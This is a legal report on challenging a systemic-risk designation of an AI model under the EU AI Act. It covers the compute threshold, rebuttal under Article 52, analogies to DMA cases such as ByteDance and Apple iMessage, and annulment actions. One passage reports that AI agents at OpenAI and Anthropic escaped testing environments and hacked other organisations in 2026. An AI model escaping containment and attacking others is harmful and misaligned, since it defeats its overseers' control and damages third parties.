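# Challenging a systemic-risk designation of an AI model in the EU courts

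## How an AI model is designated and which courts can review it

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties apply in stages. Most of the Act concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a tool for screening job applicants. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many different products. Examples include the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Act places heavier duties on companies whose general-purpose models present "systemic risk".

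Systemic risk here means a risk that stems from the capabilities of the most advanced AI models and significantly affects the EU market, either because a model reaches so many users or because it could harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has the power to decide whether a model poses such a risk, which is partly a technical question. A developer that disagrees can argue its case to the Commission and then sue in the EU courts in Luxembourg.

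### How a model acquires the status

The designation rules are in Articles 51 and 52 of the AI Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended much of the Act in July 2026 but did not change these two articles. Their wording is therefore still that of 2024, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 51* from the consolidated version of 27 July 2026.

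Article 51 classifies a model as a systemic-risk model if it meets either of two conditions. Point (a) requires "high-impact capabilities", assessed with appropriate technical tools and methods, including benchmarks. Point (b) requires a Commission decision that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those in point (a). The difference matters to anyone planning a lawsuit, because a model that meets point (a) has the status by law without any decision, even if no official has examined it. Classification is the legal status, however it arises, while designation is a Commission decision that confers it.

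High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The same definition appears in Recital 111, part of the Act's preamble, which explains the articles but is not binding. The standard is relative, so it rises whenever a laboratory releases a more advanced model. It is also hard to apply on the day of release because, according to the recital, people may understand the full range of a model's abilities only once it is on the market.

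The Act deals with this difficulty by using a number. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that a computer performs. The count covers more than the main training run. Recital 111 includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, along with other work intended to improve the model before deployment. For a sense of scale, engineers often estimate the compute of a language model's main training run as

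compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable values inside the model and tokens are the word fragments that it reads. By that estimate a model with 100 billion parameters crosses the line after about 17 trillion tokens.

Compute is only a proxy for capability. A wastefully trained model may exceed 10^25 operations without being especially capable, and an efficient one may reach the frontier with less. Point (a) still applies to the efficient model, because the compute presumption is only one way of establishing high-impact capabilities, and the Commission can also designate the model under point (b). For the wastefully trained model, the remedy is procedural.

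Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition in point (a), or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. The duty can therefore arise before training ends. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk despite meeting the condition. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model remains classified as a systemic-risk model. If the Commission learns of a model that the provider never notified it about, the Commission may designate the model itself.

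The Commission can also designate a model under Article 52(4), using the criteria in Annex XIII. It may do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts that advises on enforcement. Article 90 of the Act provides for two kinds of alert, one for a model that poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level and one for a model that meets the conditions of Article 51. Article 52(4) refers only to the first kind, although the second looks like the more natural trigger for a designation. This mismatch probably matters little, because the Commission can act without any alert, but a decision that relied solely on the second kind would give a developer an argument against it. A provider whose model is designated under Article 52(4) can ask for a reassessment after six months at the earliest.

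All of these numbers can change. The Commission may change the compute threshold, or add benchmarks and indicators to it, by delegated act, a general measure that amends or supplements non-essential parts of a law. Either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block such an act by objecting within three months. The Commission's questions and answers on general-purpose models mention both a different value and additional thresholds as possibilities. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, has done some of the preparatory work. JRC (2025) presents six external reports on how to categorise models, including one on compute thresholds.

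### The Annex XIII criteria

When the Commission considers a designation under Article 51(1)(b), it must take seven criteria into account. In the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that reproduces the Act, they are, in substance:

- (a) the number of parameters;
- (b) the quality or size of the data set, measured for example in tokens;
- (c) the compute used for training, counted in operations or inferred from a combination of variables such as estimated cost, training time and energy use;
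- (d) the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences, and the state-of-the-art thresholds for high-impact capabilities in each;
- (e) benchmarks and evaluations of what the model can do, including the number of tasks it handles without further training, its ability to learn new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it has access to;
- (f) whether its reach gives it a high impact on the EU's internal market, which the Annex presumes once the provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU;
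- (g) the number of registered end-users.

The first three items on the list describe how a developer built the model, the next two relate more closely to what it can do, and the last two measure how widely people use it. The Annex assigns no weights and sets no minimum number of criteria. Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment", which leaves the Commission considerable discretion. In its FAQ on the Act, the Commission says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for models that underlie AI agents.

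The list seems likely to lead to litigation over whether the Commission could designate a model of middling ability simply because a great many businesses use it. Article 51(1)(b) and Recital 111 suggest that it could. The article refers to capabilities "or an impact" equivalent to the high-impact standard, and the recital treats significant market impact through reach as an alternative to high capabilities. However, the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, so a developer could reply that popularity alone can never produce it. The presumption in point (f) does not settle the question, because it establishes only one of the seven criteria. Still, 10,000 business users is not a large number for a model sold through a major cloud service, and many providers would therefore start with that criterion counting against them.

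### What the status costs

All providers of general-purpose models must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Providers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate their models, test them adversarially (by trying to make them misbehave), assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and misuse, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). The Commission can fine a provider that breaches its duties up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's availability on the EU market or require the provider to withdraw or recall it. The systemic-risk status itself carries no penalty, so a developer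 that successfully challenges it avoids the extra duties and the risk of sanctions for breaching them.

### The Commission and the courts

The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, through its AI Office. Because the office is part of the Commission and not an independent agency, a company that contests a designation sues the Commission, even if AI Office staff did all the analysis. The scientific panel advises and can raise alerts, but it cannot designate a model. It has 60 members and had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

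The company can bring an action for annulment under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which asks the court to strike down an act of an EU institution. It can rely on four grounds: the institution lacked the power to act, breached an essential procedural requirement, infringed the EU Treaties or another rule of law, or misused its powers. The third ground is likely to matter most for a designation, since it covers misreadings of the AI Act and wrong assessments of the facts. Complaints about an inadequate hearing or missing reasons fall under the second ground.

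A challenge can involve both of the courts that make up the Court of Justice of the European Union. A company starts in the General Court, which hears evidence and decides questions of fact and law. The losing side can appeal to the higher court, itself called the Court of Justice, but only on points of law. In practice, the General Court is therefore the place to dispute benchmarks and compute estimates. A developer that loses there on the facts will usually find it hard to reopen them on appeal unless it can show that the judges distorted the evidence or applied the wrong legal test. In some cases, one of the Court of Justice's Advocates General first proposes a solution in a non-binding opinion.

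National courts cannot annul a Commission decision. A national judge who doubts that such a decision is valid must refer the question to the Court of Justice.

If the action succeeds, the court declares the decision void, and the Commission must then do whatever the judgment requires. The court does not make a new designation decision itself. However, the AI Act gives the EU courts "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, so they can cancel, reduce or increase them. The 2026 amendments added further express references to court review in new Articles 75a to 75d, but those articles govern the AI Office's supervision of AI systems, and the right to challenge a model's designation comes from the Treaty.

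### The two older designation tests

Like the AI Act, two earlier EU laws single out a few companies or services for stricter treatment, and companies have already challenged designations under both in court. Those cases are the closest thing to precedent for an AI developer, but how far they help depends on how similar the tests for designation are.

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is a competition-minded law about "gatekeepers", companies that stand between businesses and their customers. The Commission designates a company as a gatekeeper for particular core platform services, such as an app store, a search engine or a social network. The company must have a significant impact on the internal market, its service must be an important gateway through which businesses reach end users, and its position must be entrenched and durable, or likely to become so soon. The DMA presumes each of these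 from figures:

- impact, if the company had an annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, and offers the same core platform service in at least three member states;
- gateway, if the service had at least 45 million monthly active end users and at least 10,000 yearly active business users in the EU in the last financial year;
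- durability, if it reached those user numbers in each of the last three financial years.

A company that meets the thresholds must notify the Commission within two months, and the Commission then has 45 working days to designate it. When it notifies, the company can try to rebut the presumption that it should be designated. The Commission can also designate a company that doesn't meet the thresholds, after a market investigation, as it did in April 2024 for Apple's iPadOS.

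The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates how online services deal with illegal content and other harms. Its strictest rules apply to very large online platforms and search engines, which the Commission designates once they average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), a running guide to the law, lists Amazon, Zalando and several pornography sites among the companies that have challenged their designations. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. That designation applies to the service because of its user numbers, and does not make any OpenAI model a systemic-risk model under the AI Act.

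| | AI Act | DMA | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object of the status | A general-purpose AI model | A company, for listed core platform services | An online platform or search engine |
| Main number | More than 10^25 operations of training compute | €7.5 billion turnover or €75 billion market value, plus 45 million end users and 10,000 business users | 45 million average monthly users |
| What the number stands for | Capability, measured indirectly | Market impact and an entrenched gateway position | Reach |
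| Room for rebuttal once the number is met | Yes, exceptionally | Yes, exceptionally | None; the company can dispute the count |
| Route without the number | Capability evaluation, or designation under Annex XIII | Designation after a market investigation | None |
| Need for a Commission decision | Only for a designation; high-impact capabilities suffice by law | Always | Always |
| Main resemblance to the AI Act | – | A presumption, an exceptional rebuttal and a second route | Duties to assess and mitigate "systemic risks" |
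| Main difference from the AI Act | – | Economic facts in place of technical capability | A headcount that settles the matter |

The DMA is the closer model. Article 52 seems to borrow its structure from the DMA, including the word "exceptionally". Both laws also use a threshold of 10,000 business users, although the DMA counts active users and Annex XIII counts registered users who have access. The resemblance to the DSA is partly a matter of wording. The AI Act and the DSA both refer to systemic risks, but in the DSA these include the spread of illegal content and damage to elections, and a platform must assess them because of its size, without any prior finding that it is dangerous.

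As the table's row on Commission decisions shows, a gatekeeper or a very large platform always has a decision it can challenge in the EU courts, but an AI developer may not. If a developer's model exceeds the compute threshold and the developer notifies the Commission without objecting, systemic-risk status and all its duties may apply without the developer ever receiving a decision.

### The position in December 2026

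The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties only since 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, obtain access to a model in order to evaluate it, require measures against risks and impose fines. Refusing a request for information is punishable on its own (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as the AI Office's first choice, with formal powers in reserve, and reports that most of the relevant providers have signed the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models.

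The first serious test involves OpenAI and Anthropic. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at both companies escaped testing environments and hacked other organisations. OpenAI's models breached the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

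The Act exempts research activities, and lawyers have questioned whether it covers incidents that happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission might treat these incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The reported dispute is about what the companies did and whether the Act covers it, not whether their models are correctly classified as systemic-risk models. But only providers of systemic-risk models have a duty to assess systemic risks, so any finding that a company breached this duty would have to assume that the classification is correct.

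No designation decision has come to light. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but no such list has surfaced. The Commission, the only body that can designate a model, has not confirmed unofficial claims that it designated several in mid-2026. There is also no known judgment on a designation under the AI Act. Some models may still belong to the systemic-risk class, because a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to fall within it without any decision.

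## What a developer must show to rebut the presumption of systemic risk

A developer whose model crosses the compute threshold argues its case first to the Commission. It has about two weeks to prepare, and it may be unable to raise in court anything it leaves out. There is no known decision on such a rebuttal under the AI Act, but the rebuttal clause in the Digital Markets Act uses many of the same words, and ByteDance, the Chinese group that owns TikTok, has litigated over them. ByteDance tried in 2023 to persuade the Commission that it was not a gatekeeper. It lost before the General Court in July 2024 and appealed to the Court of Justice.

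### The wording of the two clauses

Under Article 52(2), a provider may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments to demonstrate" that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks "due to its specific characteristics". Under Article 52(3), the European Commission must reject the arguments if they are "not sufficiently substantiated" and the provider "was not able to demonstrate" that the model presents no such risks.

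Article 3(5) DMA, which the General Court sets out at length in *Bytedance v Commission* (2024), begins in nearly the same way as the AI Act's provision but adds a step that the AI Act lacks. The Commission may reject a company's arguments at once if they do not "manifestly call into question" the presumptions, and may open a market investigation if they do. A market investigation is a longer inquiry into whether the company is a gatekeeper.

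| | DMA, Article 3(5) | AI Act, Article 52(2) and (3) |
|---|---|---|
| What the company must disprove | One of the three requirements for a gatekeeper | Systemic risk |
| Where its reasons must come from | The "circumstances" in which the service operates | The model's "specific characteristics" |
| First hurdle | Arguments that "manifestly call into question" the presumptions | No separate hurdle; the provider must "demonstrate" its point |
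| Next step for a company that clears it | A market investigation | None |
| Deadline for the Commission | 45 working days | None stated |
| Status while the Commission decides | Not yet a gatekeeper | Already a systemic-risk model, if it has high-impact capabilities |

On the wording alone, the AI Act's test seems harder to satisfy than the DMA's, even though "manifestly", which looks like the most demanding word in either law, appears only in the DMA. A company that manifestly calls the DMA's presumption into question has shown that the Commission cannot simply rely on it, and the market investigation then gives the company time to make its full case. An AI developer has to prove its full case in a single submission. It must also prove a negative about what a model might do or help people to do, whereas ByteDance had to disprove one of three fairly concrete statements about its business.

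A developer could try to soften this burden by pointing to the word "and" in Article 52(3). Read literally, the article requires the Commission to reject arguments only if they are both poorly substantiated and unsuccessful. It does not cover well-documented arguments that fall short of proof. The developer could say that the Commission must then look further, perhaps by using its power to evaluate the model. The Commission would answer that the arguments have to "demonstrate" that the model does not present systemic risks, and that the classification stands until they do. The Commission is probably right, although no court has considered the question.

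Article 52(2) is also unclear about what a developer may dispute. It covers a model that meets the condition of having high-impact capabilities, so on a strict reading the developer can deny the risk but not the capabilities. That would not help a developer that used a great deal of compute to train an ordinary model. But the definition of systemic risk ties the risk to high-impact capabilities, so evidence of weak capabilities should count. The developer of a frontier model has the much harder task of arguing that a model with high-impact capabilities poses no systemic risk.

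### How ByteDance's arguments fared

TikTok launched in the EU in its current form in August 2018. By 2022 it had 125 million end users there, almost three times the DMA's threshold, and more than 10,000 business users. ByteDance's EU turnover was below the DMA's threshold in each of the three relevant years, but its worldwide market value exceeded the alternative threshold. ByteDance notified the Commission on 3 July 2023. On 5 September the Commission rejected its rebuttal without a market investigation and designated it as a gatekeeper. In court ByteDance accepted that it met the thresholds but challenged the Commission's treatment of the rebuttal.

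ByteDance first challenged the standard of proof, arguing that doubts or prima facie evidence should be enough to trigger a market investigation. The General Court disagreed. It inferred from the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" that the standard is high, and that a company's arguments must call the presumptions into question "with a high degree of plausibility". The company bears the burden of proof, but the Commission cannot demand evidence that conclusively disproves a presumption or expect the company to take excessive or unrealistic steps. The standard therefore lies somewhere between mere doubt and conclusive proof, and the judgment gives little guidance on where.

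The judges were more lenient about the kinds of evidence a company may use. The Commission may not dismiss an argument merely because it contains no figures. Recital 23 of the DMA expressly excludes only economic arguments about market definition or efficiencies. A company may rely on any other argument that relates directly to one of the presumptions.

ByteDance argued that its market value was a poor measure of its weight in the EU, because that value came mainly from China and the EU supplied less than 5% of its revenue. The General Court considered the origin of the value irrelevant, because a company can spend money earned in China on strengthening its position in Europe. ByteDance mentioned cultural and regulatory barriers facing its Asian businesses, but it produced no evidence that they prevented such spending, and TikTok's rapid growth in the EU suggested that they did not.

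ByteDance also argued that, unlike Meta and Alphabet, it had no ecosystem, meaning a set of connected services that makes it harder for users to leave and for rivals to compete. This argument failed mainly because ByteDance had not explained to the Commission which services it offered in the EU or how they related to one another, although it was in the best position to do so. Even with that detail, the argument would not have succeeded, because a service can be a gateway on its own and TikTok had grown to about half the size of Facebook and Instagram without an ecosystem comparable to Meta's.

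ByteDance had better data on "multi-homing", the use of several competing services in parallel. About 82% of TikTok's users were also on Instagram and 77% on Facebook, while only 48% of Instagram's users and 38% of Facebook's were on TikTok. ByteDance took this as a sign that TikTok had not locked its users in. But on every network that ByteDance listed, more than 65% of users were on two others as well, so if multi-homing were enough, hardly any social network could be a gatekeeper, even though the DMA expressly covers them. The data also left out how much people used each service, and the Commission had noted that TikTok's users, especially young ones, spent more time there than on other networks. The percentages differed because Facebook and Instagram had been in Europe for longer.

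Finally, ByteDance argued that it was a recent entrant whose position was not yet secure. It said that Meta's Reels and Alphabet's Shorts had copied its short-video format and grown quickly, and that some users and advertisers had left TikTok. The General Court replied that an "entrenched and durable" position does not have to be unassailable and that TikTok had gained more users than it lost. Competition from Meta and Alphabet was weak evidence because the DMA is especially concerned with whether companies that are not gatekeepers can compete. The fact that a company was a challenger in 2018 also did not prevent it from being a gatekeeper by 2023. ByteDance argued more broadly that designation would impose compliance costs on a challenger and so defeat the DMA's purpose, but the Court disregarded that argument because it did not relate to any of the presumptions.

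The Commission also made mistakes, but they did not help ByteDance. It wrongly dismissed ByteDance's low EU turnover and its advertising figures as irrelevant. Low turnover cannot rebut the presumption alone, but it can support other arguments, and the advertising figures were relevant because businesses use advertisements to reach TikTok's users. Under settled case law, a faulty reason leads to annulment only if it could have had a decisive effect on the outcome. The turnover error could not have had that effect because ByteDance had no other successful argument about market impact for the low turnover to support. The advertising error could not either, because the Commission had also given a sound second reason for rejecting the figures, which was that they did not show how much TikTok mattered to businesses that reach customers by posting videos or working with influencers. The court also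 held that the Commission had breached ByteDance's right to be heard in finding that it had an ecosystem, but this breach did not change the outcome.

This part of the judgment is unfavourable to AI developers because a designation decision will often give several reasons for rejecting each argument, and showing an error in one of them is not enough.

### Evidence that came too late

ByteDance told the court that TikTok had only 5–10% of the combined EU users of nine online platforms, but it had not given the Commission this figure. The figure might have helped, because Microsoft had used similar data to avoid designation for two services. Microsoft had shown the Commission that its search engine Bing accounted for 3.6% of search activity and was 25 times smaller than Google Search, and that its browser Edge accounted for 5.8% of browser activity and was ten times smaller than Chrome.

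The General Court refused to consider ByteDance's new figure because its task was to decide whether the Commission had wrongly assessed the arguments it received, not whether better arguments could have succeeded. A company may bring new material to court only to contest a point of law or fact in the decision that it had no earlier chance to address. The judges added that the comparison was flawed in any case because it included other types of service, such as YouTube. They also said that a network half the size of its largest rivals is in a different position from Bing.

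The General Court applied the rule strictly to a second item, a chart of services that had imitated TikTok. ByteDance relied on the chart to show that it faced competition from companies other than gatekeepers. The DMA's implementing rules require a company to tie each argument to one of the three requirements. Some of the same data had been in ByteDance's notification, but the court held the chart inadmissible because that data was in the section on whether TikTok was an important gateway, not the one on whether its position was entrenched.

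Rebuttals under the Digital Markets Act can succeed, as Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small* recounts. In 2023 the Commission accepted Samsung's arguments about its web browser outright. It opened market investigations into the rebuttals for Bing, Edge, Microsoft's advertising service and Apple's iMessage, and designated none of them. *Opera loses EU court fight to have Microsoft Edge labelled a gatekeeper* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Opera, a rival browser company, challenged the Edge decision and lost. Companies with a plausible case have therefore benefited from reaching a market investigation, which makes the lack of one in the AI Act a greater disadvantage for developers.

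### The appeal

The Court of Justice heard ByteDance's appeal on 12 May 2026 in its Grand Chamber of 15 judges, which it reserves for important cases. *ByteDance argues EU court wrongly assessed its rebuttal of tech gatekeeper status* (Crofts, 2026) reports that the company said it needed only to "call into question" its gatekeeper status, not disprove it. ByteDance argued that Article 3(5) contains two tests, one for escaping designation altogether and a lighter one for obtaining a market investigation. It said the General Court had merged them into a single standard that was too high for obtaining an investigation.

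This reading makes some practical sense. A company with only one chance to submit its arguments can hardly predict how much evidence the Commission will want, and the Wolters Kluwer commentary considers it reasonable to separate rebutting the presumption from rebutting the designation. The commentary doubts that the separation would help companies much, because "manifestly" already requires unmistakably clear evidence. Two of the judges asked whether the tests would produce the same results anyway. The Commission argued for a single standard, with the burden of proof on the company throughout, including during a market investigation. It also claimed discretion over whether to open such an investigation.

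The parties argued about multi-homing again. ByteDance's lawyer told the judges that 70–80% of TikTok's users were also on several other platforms, so businesses could reach them elsewhere (Foo, 2026, *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court*). A Commission lawyer replied that particular groups of users might still depend on TikTok. On appeal, ByteDance needs to show that the General Court distorted this evidence or misunderstood what a gateway is.

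In an opinion of 15 October 2026, Advocate General Biondi proposed that the Court dismiss the appeal. The Court had asked for an opinion on only part of the case (Schrepel, 2026, *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*). Biondi called the General Court's use of "exceptionally" unfortunate but kept the "high degree of plausibility" standard of proof, under which a company's arguments must be "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". This standard requires more than the doubts ByteDance wanted to rely on, but less than certainty.

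Advocate General Biondi agreed with ByteDance on one point of law. Under Article 3(5), the Commission "may" open a market investigation when it receives sufficiently strong arguments. The Commission read this as letting it choose whether to investigate, but in Biondi's view it cannot reject such arguments without investigating. Biondi also considers that a company must submit all its rebuttal material with the notification and cannot add to it afterwards.

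The Court had not given judgment by early December 2026. If the judges adopt Biondi's reasoning, the effect on AI developers will be mixed. They will gain an argument by analogy. If compelling arguments oblige the Commission to investigate a would-be gatekeeper, a developer can say that a compelling file obliges the Commission to test the model before rejecting the file. The analogy is imperfect because Article 52 has no investigation stage. Biondi's discomfort with "exceptionally" might also help, since the word appears in Article 52(2). A developer could argue that it refers to how rarely rebuttals will succeed, not to how strong the proof must be, but would still have to deal with the word "demonstrate" in the same provision.

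The General Court excluded material that ByteDance had not given the Commission during the administrative procedure. That seems to leave room for a developer to add material while the Commission is still considering the file. Biondi's version, as Schrepel reports it, leaves no room for additions even at that stage.

### Competition law and the case for speed

Schrepel objects that the standard has no roots in competition law, although the DMA deals with much the same companies and problems. Schrepel searched 1,061 judgments and found the phrase "high degree of plausibility" only in the Bytedance judgment itself. Biondi's opinion cites twelve judgments, none of them for a rule on how to prove or rebut dominance, the position of market power that Article 102 TFEU forbids companies to abuse.

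In an Article 102 case, the authority must prove an infringement. Very large market shares are normally evidence of dominance, but the company can rebut that evidence under the ordinary rules of proof. The Court of Justice held in *Intel* in 2017 that if the company submits evidence during the procedure that its conduct could not have shut out competitors, the Commission must analyse it. Case law also allows a company to present evidence for the first time before the General Court, though ByteDance relied on that case law without success. Schrepel concludes that the DMA as Biondi reads it is the inverse of competition law on each of these points, and attributes this to the DMA's design rather than to a mistake in the opinion.

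The General Court reasoned that the legislature intended this difference between the DMA and competition law. Competition cases require long investigations of complex facts and usually start after the harm has happened. The DMA's presumptions are meant to let the Commission designate gatekeepers quickly, and they would not save much time if a company could hold back its best evidence until trial. The court therefore treated the competition cases on late evidence as part of a different legal framework.

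That answer is persuasive for the DMA, where the Commission has 45 working days to decide. It is less persuasive for the AI Act, which gives the developer two weeks but sets no deadline for the Commission. The Commission also has less need for speed under the AI Act, because the developer's duties apply by law while it considers the file. A developer could fairly ask why it must finish its case in two weeks when the Commission can take a year. Still, both laws provide for arguments "with" the notification, and a court would probably start from those words. It might also be reluctant to let a developer withhold safety tests from the regulator and then produce them in court.

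A better reason for treating the two laws differently is that user counts are closer to what the DMA is meant to identify than training compute is to capability. A service with 125 million users is quite likely to be an important gateway. Training compute is a weaker guide to capability, and the compute threshold does not rise automatically as the most advanced models improve. As more models cross it while remaining far from the frontier, it becomes harder to argue that a model above the threshold without high-impact capabilities is an exception.

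### The exception for significant banks

EU banking law contains a similar exception, and the courts have read it narrowly. The European Central Bank directly supervises "significant" euro-area banks, including those with assets above €30 billion. A bank over that limit can avoid the classification if "particular circumstances" make it inappropriate. The ECB's framework regulation requires a strict interpretation of those words.

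Landeskreditbank Baden-Württemberg, a development bank owned by a German state, was well above the limit. It argued that its business carried little risk and that the German authorities could supervise it adequately. The General Court rejected the argument in 2017, and the Court of Justice upheld that judgment in *Landeskreditbank* (C-450/17 P) on 8 May 2019. The bank needed to show that national supervision would not just be adequate but would achieve the regulation's objectives better than supervision by the ECB, and it had not tried to do so.

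The bank may well have been right about its own risk profile, but it lost because its evidence did not address the test it had to meet. Evidence of low risk is directly relevant for an AI developer, because the test in Article 52(2) is the absence of systemic risk. But the case suggests that EU judges will hold a company to the exact terms of an exception, and that showing a model is reasonably safe would not satisfy a provision that requires proof of no systemic risk.

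### What an AI rebuttal file would contain

The most promising candidate is a model whose compute overstates its ability. Developers often train small models on far more text than would be efficient, because small models cost less to run. A model with 30 billion parameters trained on 60 trillion tokens uses

6 × (30 × 10^9) × (60 × 10^12) ≈ 1.08 × 10^25 operations,

which is just over the line, although a larger model trained with the same compute would normally be more capable. The file should begin with a feature of this kind, since the reason for the exception must lie in the model's "specific characteristics". It should explain how the developer spent the compute and why that produced less capability than the number implies.

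The developer's main evidence would be a comparison with the most advanced models, because high-impact capabilities are defined by reference to them. Microsoft succeeded with data showing that its services were ten and 25 times smaller than the leaders, while TikTok failed at half the leaders' size. Benchmark scores do not translate into ratios like these, but a model only slightly behind the frontier is closer to TikTok's position. The developer should name the models it uses for comparison, run them on the same tests under the same conditions, and choose tests that still separate the strongest models from weaker ones.

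ByteDance's data on multi-homing failed partly because they counted users without measuring how intensively they used each service. A developer would leave a similar gap if it reported how its model answers simple questions but not what it can do with tools, long running times and skilled prompting. The Commission would point to the omission, which is an "easily identifiable" weakness on Biondi's formulation. Reporting only a few flattering benchmarks would be a similar weakness. The General Court gave little weight to ByteDance's figures on registered business users because they covered a small and unrepresentative group.

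A developer that argues low risk as well as low capability should address each danger separately. Recital 110 of the AI Act mentions help with developing weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and models that copy themselves, among others. For each, the developer needs test results or a concrete reason why the model cannot contribute to the harm, preferably confirmed by outside testers. The developer should also address foreseeable improvements to the model. TikTok's growth counted heavily against it in court, and the Commission could reasonably ask what a modest amount of further training would add to a model that looks harmless today.

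It makes sense to sort all this evidence by legal element, even though Article 52 does not expressly require it. A developer should state which results show a lack of high-impact capabilities and which show a lack of systemic risk, and repeat any result that supports both. ByteDance could not rely on some of its data because it had put them under the wrong heading.

Timing will be the main practical difficulty, because the two weeks can start before training ends. Developers allocate compute in advance and can therefore know early that they will cross the threshold (recital 112). A developer then has no finished model to test. It can offer results from smaller models and partly trained versions, along with a forecast of the final model's performance, but a forecast may not "demonstrate" much. The sensible course is to prepare the file before training starts, describe every pending test in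 the notification, and send the results as soon as they exist. The developer can then say that the later results only support arguments it made on time, though it is uncertain whether that would work under Biondi's approach.

A developer whose rebuttal the Commission rejects may not get a second chance to persuade it, because the right to request reassessment of a designation, which requires "objective, detailed and new reasons", does not extend to that developer. Even if the Commission accepts that a model lacks high-impact capabilities, it could still designate the model under Article 52(4) on the basis of the model's reach. In that procedure, however, the developer does not start with the compute presumption against it, and the Commission has to justify the designation under the Annex XIII criteria.

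### Arguments that would probably fail

Some arguments a developer might make have little to do with the model. ByteDance argued that compliance would be costly and that heavier duties would help larger rivals, but the General Court agreed with the Commission that both arguments were irrelevant. A developer's small revenue, its location outside the EU and the benefits of its products are no more likely to count. These may be good reasons to change the law, but they don't concern characteristics of the model that bear on its risk.

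A developer can use the argument that 10^25 operations is an outdated threshold to explain why its own model falls short of the frontier. If it argues only that a great many models now exceed the threshold, it is objecting to the rule itself and faces the same problem as ByteDance did with its argument about multi-homing. The judges rejected that argument, which would have exempted nearly every social network.

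It is less clear whether a developer can rely on limited distribution. The DMA allows a company to rely on the circumstances in which its service operates, but the AI Act refers to the characteristics of the model, and the number of customers is not obviously a characteristic of the model. The developer could point out that the definition of systemic risk mentions reach, although reach is only one of the ways a model can affect the EU market, and a model with few users can still have foreseeable effects on public safety.

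Many developers would want to rely on their safeguards. Filters that screen a chatbot's answers are part of the service built around the model, so they are weak evidence about the model itself. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes the model, and a developer could reasonably call the result a specific characteristic. The Commission could answer that further training can remove the refusals, and that the Act already requires providers of systemic-risk models to mitigate their risks. If mitigation were enough to escape the classification, a provider that mitigated the risks once would no longer be required to do so.

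## Which decisions can be challenged, by whom and by what deadline

A developer can challenge its model's systemic-risk status in court only if there is an act the court can annul. The developer must also have standing, meaning a close enough connection to that act, and must sue within about ten weeks. A developer that receives a formal designation will usually meet these conditions. The position is less clear for a developer whose model has the status without any decision.

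### The iMessage ruling

An action for annulment can challenge only an act whose binding legal effects distinctly change the applicant's legal position. The judges look at the act's content, its context and the powers of the body that adopted it. Its form is irrelevant, so a letter may qualify, and heading a document "decision" is not enough. The General Court of the European Union used this test to decide part of its 8 July 2026 judgment on three actions brought by Apple (*Judgment of the General Court*, 2026).

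In July 2023 Apple notified the Commission that iMessage met the DMA's thresholds. It argued, however, that iMessage did not belong to the relevant category of core platform service, which covers messaging that works without public telephone numbers, and that it was in any case not an important gateway. The Commission rejected the first argument but found the second strong enough to justify a market investigation. In February 2024 it closed the investigation without designating iMessage, but maintained that the service belonged to the category. Apple challenged that finding in each of the three decisions that contained it: the one designating Apple for other services, the one opening the investigation and the one closing it.

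The General Court held all of these challenges inadmissible. As a rule, only the operative part of a decision (the articles stating what the Commission has decided) can change a company's legal position. Judges review the reasoning only if it is the essential basis for the operative part or could change its substance. The operative part of the designation decision did not mention iMessage, and the DMA imposes no duties on a service merely because it falls into a listed category.

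Apple replied that the finding still had consequences, because rivals could cite it when asking the Commission to designate iMessage and the Commission could treat the point as settled. The court answered that the Commission would have to make a fresh assessment. Apple also said that the finding had already affected how national authorities and courts applied EU telecoms law, but the court considered that law a separate regime in which the Commission's finding is not binding. The right to an effective remedy did not help Apple either, because it affects how judges interpret the conditions for bringing an action but cannot remove them.

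An AI developer could face the same obstacle after a successful rebuttal. If the Commission accepted that a model presents no systemic risk but stated in its reasons that the model has high-impact capabilities, the developer could not sue to have that statement removed.

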